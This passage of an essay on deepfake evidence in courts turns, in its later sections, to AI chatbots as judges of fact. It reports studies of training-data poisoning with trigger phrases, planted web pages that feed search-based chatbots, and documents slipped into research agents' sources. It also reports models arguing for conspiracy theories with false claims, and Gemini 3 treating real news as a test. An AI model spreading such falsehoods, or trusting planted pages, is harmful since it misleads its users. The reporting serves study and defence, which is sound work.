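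A fabrication in Texas did more damage, leading a grand jury to indict an innocent person. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a confidential informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the public learned of the fabrication only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that the informant used generative AI. Grand juries hear the prosecution's evidence without a defence lawyer in the room, and Rule 901 does not apply to them, so a stricter version of the rule would not have prevented the indictment.

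### Genuine recordings called fake

Courts have been firmer with lawyers who call real recordings fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer in New York State told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the court threw out the judgment because of such remarks. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, cites both rulings as protection against the liar's dividend in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

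The minister in the bribe case could say on television that nobody can trust video any more, but the minister's lawyer would need evidence about this particular clip to make that argument to a jury. Mitchell, writing for a Berkeley law journal's blog, adds that professional conduct rules already forbid lawyers to make claims with no factual basis.

Canada's evidence statute sets about the same low bar for electronic documents as Rule 901. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's non-binding guidance on synthetic evidence. Under this guidance, judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because deepfakes exist, but they should not dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that the technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera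 footage.

The court that decided *Medow* sits without juries, so the same judge decides whether to admit a recording and whether to believe it, then gives reasons that a higher court can check. An American jury gives no reasons, so the losing side never learns whether the jurors thought the video was fake. In either country, an accused person who rightly says a recording is fake may struggle to support that claim, because the police hold the original file. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

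### How well jurors might judge

The lay people in Tan and colleagues' experiment often misjudged dispute photographs, but their accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% when they were nearly guessing to 82% when they were certain. The fastest fifth of judgements were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people took longer over pictures they could not make up their minds about. People who wrongly rejected genuine receipts often cited creases and warping, which are normal in thermal paper.

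The four AI models in the same experiment never called a genuine photograph synthetic, so a verdict of "synthetic" from one of them would be strong evidence that an image is fake. But they caught only 44.1% of the fakes on average, so their verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and of less than 1.1 for images from the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect. The genuine photographs came from public sources, so the models may have seen some of them in training, in which case their perfect score on those photographs would overstate their accuracy on new ones.

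Asking several models whether an image is real is not much better than asking one. All four models missed the same fake 38.8% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People often caught what the models missed. One participant rejected a fake that all four models called real, because it showed burnt toast served beside fresh tomatoes and nobody would plate inedible food that way. But on 15.2% of the images, both the people and the models were wrong.

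A jury might do better than these participants, who saw each picture without testimony or any account of where it came from. It might also do worse, because the participants knew that some pictures were fake. Most of those who explained their judgements wrote in Chinese, and none were chosen for legal or forensic training, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well American jurors would do.

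Few mock-jury experiments have tested deepfakes, and the closest evidence comes from older studies of other visual evidence. In 1997 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn gave mock jurors a case about a man who had fallen from a building, and varied whether the position of the body suggested an accident or a suicide. When one side showed an animation of its theory, jurors more often reached conclusions that contradicted the physical evidence, even though they knew the animation was a reconstruction.

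Fabricated video can also mislead the witnesses on whom Rule 901 relies. In a 2010 experiment at the University of Warwick, Kimberley Wade and colleagues had people play a gambling game beside a partner, and later accused the partner of cheating. Nearly 40% of those who saw a doctored video of the cheating signed a statement that they had witnessed it themselves, compared with about 10% of those who were told that a video existed and about 5% of those who heard nothing about one. A witness who watches a fake clip before the trial may sincerely swear that it shows what he saw.

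### The case for a stricter judge

Some scholars want judges to keep doubtful recordings away from juries. Under the present Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, would require a party offering a suspected fake to show that its value outweighs its prejudicial effect. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, argues in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that fake evidence is old, but that more people can now make it, and more convincingly, than ever before. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, would have the judge rather than the jury decide whether a recording is genuine. The rules committee rejected her proposal in 2024.

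Whether stricter judges would help depends on how well jurors discount doubtful evidence. Suppose the bribe clip has a 40% chance of being genuine. If genuine, it proves guilt. If fake, it has no bearing on guilt, which is otherwise as likely as not. A careful juror should then put the chance of guilt at 70%, which is enough for a civil verdict but not for a criminal conviction. Excluding the clip would return the chance to 50%, and a civil claimant would lose because the court had excluded useful evidence. But in a criminal trial, a juror who took the clip at face value would convict a defendant with a 30% chance of being innocent. A deepfake kept about a third of its effect on Clark and Lewandowsky's participants after a specific warning, so at least some jurors would probably discount a doubtful clip too little.

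In 2020 Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who studies technology policy, made the best-known case for leaving the rules alone. She argued that courts had dealt with altered photographs and edited digital files for years, and that the procedures they had developed would also work for deepfakes. But she expected trials to become more expensive, and warned that jurors might start to demand technical proof that ordinary evidence is real, which would favour the side that can afford it.

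Cheng similarly expects people to treat video with caution once faking it is easy, as they already treat a stranger's oral account because lying is easy. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, extend the argument to fakes that no expert could ever detect. They think juries could still judge a recording as they judge testimony, using cross-examination and evidence about its context.

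Cheng concedes that jurors will make mistakes while they learn, but argues that they also trust eyewitnesses too much and that courts generally manage this without special rules. The comparison weakens his case, because mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to well over half of the American convictions that the Innocence Project, a legal charity, has helped overturn with DNA evidence. In 2011, concern about such mistakes led New Jersey's highest court to require jury instructions on the subject and hearings before a judge.

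### The proposed federal rules in December 2026

The committee has worked on two AI rules. Proposed Rule 707 covers output that a party openly presents as the product of AI, such as a face-recognition match that an officer obtained by running software. The output would have to meet the reliability standards for expert evidence if a human would need to be an expert to give the same opinion. The rule would presumably also cover a deepfake detector's verdict if a party offered it without an expert.

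The other is a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), on suspected fakes. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. The draft's commentary says that a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at that second step, because witnesses can mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The rule would also apply to newspapers and official documents that Rule 902 accepts without a witness.

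| Approach | What lets a disputed clip in | Who decides whether it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | The jury |
| Grossman and Grimm | Its value outweighs its prejudicial effect | The jury, if the judge admits it |
| Delfino | The judge finds it more likely genuine than not | The judge |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | No real evidence of fakery, or the judge finds it more likely genuine than not | The jury, if the judge admits it |

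Requiring a challenger to produce some evidence stops liars from forcing an expensive inquiry just by calling a recording fake. The rule is harder on an innocent person facing a perfect fake, who will find nothing wrong in the file and needs an alibi or a contradicting record. Brinsa counts eight warning signs that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has suggested listing in the commentary. At most two concern what a viewer can see or hear, and the rest include missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item.

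Neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) was in force by December 2026. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in 2025. In May 2026 it declined to send the rule forward and rewrote it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee was keeping Rule 901(c) ready for later use. On 15 October it heard from experts, including Shira Anderson of OpenAI, who said she did not think there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

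The committee is waiting mainly because it has seen few cases. In a Federal Judicial Center survey in early 2026, only 15 of 931 responding judges had seen a litigant challenge a recording as a deepfake. Of the judges who had not, 82% would already demand some initial evidence before looking into such a claim, and 55% of those with an opinion favoured changing the rules. But the survey counted only challenges, so it missed any fakes that nobody questioned. Courts could estimate how many there are by having specialists trace a random sample of admitted recordings back to the people and devices that made them. If they traced 300 and found no fakes, the true rate among admitted recordings would probably be below 1%.

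### Powers that public debate lacks, and their price

Courts can put a witness at far greater risk than any fact-checker can. A court can order the person who filmed the minister to testify, while a newspaper can only ask for an interview. The court can also jail a witness who refuses and compel a platform to hand over its upload records. Lying under oath in a federal court carries up to five years in prison. But a forger can refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them, and Kolakowski's decision shows that judges do not always seek punishment.

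Courts also have to reach a decision, unlike people arguing on social media. If the jury cannot tell whether the clip is real, the side with the burden of proof loses, and the case ends even though the factual question remains open.

Testing whether a recording is genuine is slow and expensive. A federal civil case typically takes about three years to reach trial. An expert who charges $400 an hour and needs 20 hours to examine a video would cost $8,000, more than many disputes over a dented car are worth. People in such disputes will usually have to accept a doubtful photograph or give up the claim. Pfefferkorn, Cheng and Diamantis and colleagues all rely on cross-examination, but it is rare. Only about 2% of federal criminal defendants go to trial, and most of the rest plead guilty. A defendant faced with a fake video must decide whether to plead guilty before any jury sees it, and may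 not be able to pay anyone to examine the file.

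## AI models as judges of fact and as users of others' facts

Someone who cannot pay an expert to examine a file can ask a chatbot about it in seconds. The answer may change the person's beliefs, but it deserves trust only if the model responds differently to true and false claims. Whether it does depends on how the developer trained and instructed the model, and on what other people have published.

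### Arguing with a model about a conspiracy theory

In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

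Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and changed one feature at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. It worked about as well when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to persuade them (9.1 points), presented the exchange as a debate (11.9) or roughly halved the length of the model's replies (13.8). The effect shrank to 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the other changes may have had small effects.

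A second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2 and lowered belief from 80.5 to 65.9. Belief changed by 1.4 points among people who chatted with the model about an unrelated subject. The 2024 result therefore held up, though belief fell somewhat less, by 14% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. The fall in the second experiment matches evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 against the theory, compared with 1.8 for Martel and Rand's warning labels. A conversation is thus not much stronger than a label, but it worked on people who had already made up their minds.

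Participants who distrusted AI still changed their views by more than ten points, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than who made them. A single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the conversation's effect. An inquiry could likewise answer the reasons people give for doubting its findings, although its staff could not write to everyone individually.

Facts are scarcest in the first days after an event, when rumours spread quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested similar conversations within eleven days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points compared with people who discussed something else, and by about 6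 points compared with people who read a list of known facts. The public knew so little about Trump's attacker that the model relied less on evidence and more on urging patience and asking questions.

The effect on later beliefs was mixed. Two months after the first Trump conversations, participants had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on his life. The Kirk conversations did not make people less suspicious about a mass shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. Neither experiment involved a disputed recording, so neither tested how well a model could defend genuine footage that people call fake.

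### Models that argue for falsehoods

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

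| Model | Rise in belief when told to promote the theory | Fall in belief when told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

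Except for the version of GPT-4o told to be accurate, these models raised belief about as easily as they lowered it. A convincing argument from one of them is therefore almost no evidence for its conclusion unless the user knows the model's instructions. In the first experiment, people rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative than the one that debunked it.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers told it to raise belief. Newer models have come out since, so the ranking may have changed. The differences between models still suggest that a model's resistance to spreading falsehoods depends on its developer's choices.

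Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at misleading people, but no less effective at debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told both to be accurate and to argue for the theory, it failed to argue for it, often because the accurate facts it gave were evidence against it. In the rest, it persuaded people partly by arranging true facts misleadingly, which a fact-checker who tests one statement at a time would not catch.

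A correction straight after the conversation promoting the theory left belief lower than at the start, but victims of a real campaign would rarely get one so quickly. People were also more cautious about what they would post. A debunking conversation cut the share willing to post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by 9 points at most.

### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

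X users can tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and they usually get a public answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, so supporters of each party may end up relying on different AI models to judge facts.

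On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) gives a lower figure for Grok of about 54%, from work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. Because the professionals disagreed with one another about 40% of the time, agreement with them does not show how often Grok was right.

Agreement rates also hide the mistakes that do most harm in a dispute over a recording. Grok told users that the genuine video of Netanyahu in a café was a deepfake, and anyone who wanted to believe he was dead could cite that answer. *Fact-check?* also describes an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, which found that Grok's answers often reached small audiences. The posts people asked about overlapped little with those that received Community Notes, so Grok covers posts that the volunteers miss.

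People use chatbots for news despite being wary of them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of the US adults who get news from chatbots said they had seen information there that they believed was wrong. About a third found it hard to tell what was true. In 2025, 7% of news consumers worldwide used chatbots for news every week, as did 15% of those under 25.

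### Dependence on a few companies

The chatbot a person uses partly determines which journalism they see. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots from four companies. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. These differences may reflect law as much as quality, because the BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its site and some companies comply more than others.

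A company can also change its chatbot's answers for every user at once. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, and then published those instructions. Of the five leading chatbots in the study, only Grok and Claude have their instructions published in a form that researchers could quote. People noticed the change quickly because Grok replies in public. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders would struggle to detect a subtler slant. Like the news agency in the reputation model, a company that is unlikely to be caught has less to lose by slanting its chatbot's answers.

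Agreement among chatbots, like agreement among several clips of one event, is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Three chatbots that took their answer from the same web page provide little more evidence than one. Suzgun and colleagues found the same wrong answers recurring across all four companies' models on questions in Hindi, which suggests that the chatbots shared a weakness in search.

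### How facts get into a model

A model takes in facts through training and through live search. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well in an enormous collection of text. Claims that appear often in the collection tend to appear in the model's answers, and the model keeps no reliable record of where each one came from. The collection stops at a cutoff date, so for later events a chatbot needs live search, in which the model writes a query, a search engine returns web pages and the model writes an answer from them.

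To corrupt a model through its training data, someone has to publish pages that developers will collect. It may not take many pages. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Gibberish is easier to produce than a believable falsehood, so the number of documents needed to plant false facts may be different.

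Planted facts could also be hard to notice. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on documents that confidently described things that do not exist. When the researchers asked the models whether real and fictional things were real, the models still gave "real" a probability of about 95% for the real ones. A developer who checked only whether general knowledge had survived would therefore see nothing wrong.

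Propaganda networks publish enough to affect both routes. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 on some 150 websites that few people read. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found a rate of about 5%. NewsGuard had asked specifically about falsehoods the network had spread, which may explain much of the difference.

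*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alyukov's team associated the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites with data voids, subjects on which little reliable material exists, rather than with the volume of propaganda. If that is right, honest institutions can protect a subject by publishing about it.

### Planted pages and invented studies

Guerra and colleagues tested how easily a liar could fill a data void. They invented 56 claims that nobody had written about, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one web page for each. The page about aircraft cited an imaginary professor and safety study. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited it carried a warning.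 Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

The page appeared in 42.3% of answers when the researchers had put it on an established site or submitted it to Google themselves. The two figures imply that pages on new sites, left for search engines to find, almost never appeared in answers. Search engines therefore already stop the attacks that take the least effort. But the first hours after an explosion in a town without reporters are also a data void, and a forger may be the first to publish.

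AI research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, can be misled by a single planted document. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added documents supporting false conclusions to the material that such agents searched. Without these documents, no report endorsed a false conclusion. One document raised the share to 54.7% on average, and adding more made little difference. The share was highest, at 85.5%, when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, because it did no further research that could contradict them.

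If such an agent endorsed 90% of the true conclusions it encountered, its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in cases where someone had planted a document. A volunteer's opinion that a muted video looks real has the same likelihood ratio.

The models behind most of these agents classified the same documents as misleading when Zhu and colleagues asked them to check, but often failed to spot the falsehoods during a longer task. Telling the agents to verify claims and adding a second agent to check the report cut the rate to 15% with one model, but left it at 62% with another.

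### Errors in news answers

Chatbots do much better on ordinary news. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's BBC reports in six languages. The six chatbots they tested answered 88.1% correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

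More than 70% of the chatbots' errors arose because the search missed the right page or found a similar one with different details. This happened most in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%. One Hindi report said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English pages that put the share at 10–12% and answered from those.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists who graded about 3,000 complete AI answers found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources.

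Small falsehoods in a question lowered chatbots' scores far more. The researchers altered one detail in each question about American and Canadian news, such as who had produced a statistic. Four chatbots' scores fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Disputes over fakes often begin with questions like these, because someone fooled by a clip asks about the event as though it had happened.

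These scores also depend on journalists' reporting. With web search switched off, the chatbots answered only 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions correctly. News executives expect Google to send them about 43% fewer readers within three years, according to a Reuters Institute survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite. If AI answers take those readers, publishers will have less money for the reporting that those answers rely on.

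### Rejecting news that is true

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, a Wired journalist asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that any such reports came from misinformation, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

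Two days later ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so CJR blames the software that decides whether a question needs a search. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power. Besides lacking the news, the chatbots told people who had heard it correctly that someone had misled them.

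Giving an AI model evidence does not always correct its errors. In May 2026 a user complained that Microsoft's Copilot still called the US capture of Maduro fake after he gave it links to the New York Times and the defence department. This is his own account, in *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro* (Coleman, 2026), and nobody else appears to have checked it.

Google's Gemini 3 had a related problem with dates. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that, before the model had internet access, it accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trying to trick it when he told it the year. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating a newsletter about current AI systems as fiction.

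*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, February 2026) quotes some of the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro generated before answering. Given genuine search results about the vice president hosting a radio show, the model wrote that they were "almost certainly simulated" and that it appeared to be taking a test. It still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time.

Developers do test models on invented scenarios, so a model has some reason to suspect that the reports it sees are invented. Suppose its training leads it to give an event a probability of one in a thousand, and a news outlet is 50 times as likely to report the event if it happened as if it didn't. One outlet's report raises the probability to only about 5%. Reports from three such outlets, if independent, would raise it to 99%. But if a single test-writer could have invented all three, they count as one and the probability stays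 near 5%. A viewer faces the same problem when one forger could have made every clip of an event.

More suspicion would protect models from planted pages but make them deny more real news. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to qualify or leave out claims with weak support. An agent that followed this instruction would also qualify or leave out a report of a real massacre if only one reporter had reached the site.

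### Which sources models favour

When sources conflict, naming them changes how likely a model is to give each answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this on 13 downloadable models, all now fairly old. Each model was given two tables that disagreed about an invented person or thing, with and without named sources. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. In the Minneapolis case, this ranking would have favoured the White House over the woman whose arrest photograph it altered.

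When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice, the models switched to favouring it over the government's, and it hardly mattered whether the second copy came from another account. But when the researchers showed the table once and listed two accounts as its sources, the models still favoured the government's. Repeated text influenced them much more than the number of sources. Extra training on a small model removed more than three quarters of this bias, so developers can probably reduce it.

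| Signal | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranking institution instead of a low-ranking one | Agents adopted false conclusions 61% of the time instead of 46% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Research paper instead of a social media post | 61% instead of 38% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Correct technical terms or statistics | Odds that ChatGPT's search retrieved the page about doubled | Guerra and colleagues |
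| Named author, organisation and date | Odds of retrieval 12% lower | Guerra and colleagues |
| The same text repeated | Reversed the preference for governments | Schuster and colleagues |
| Two sources listed for one text | Little change | Schuster and colleagues |

A forger can produce every signal that the table shows worked. Technical terms and statistics are easy to add, and an AI model can write something that looks like a research paper in a minute. The institution's standing was only a name typed into the document, though the agents could have checked it. In Spence's terms, none of these signals is harder for a liar to produce than for an honest publisher.

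### An experiment with signed sources

Digital signatures could make publishers' names harder to forge, but none of these experiments included them. Researchers could test them by staging several hundred small events, so that they knew what had happened, and writing one true and one false report of each. They would show both reports to a model with live search and ask it which to believe. The true report would sometimes carry a valid signature from a known news agency and sometimes none. The false one would sometimes carry a signature from an unknown organisation, a broken signature, or only a written claim that a news agency had signed it.

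The sentence is the most important of these conditions. A model cannot verify a signature by reading it, so the researchers would have to run the test with and without software that can. If the sentence persuaded models as often as a valid signature did, forgers could copy the sentence and would not need a valid signature.

The researchers should also vary corroboration separately, by adding either a second report from an independent publisher or a copy of the first. Some test questions should concern real events from after the models' training, to see whether a signature makes a model less likely to call surprising news fake. In some cases a real government should sign the false report, because a government could easily deceive a model that accepted every signed document.

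For each condition, the researchers would calculate the likelihood ratio of the model's approval and compare it with that of a human fact-checker given the same reports. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would take about 390 events in each condition. An AI company could run the test in a few days, and newsrooms deciding whether to sign their articles would learn whether signing affects how the AI models that now read them judge them.
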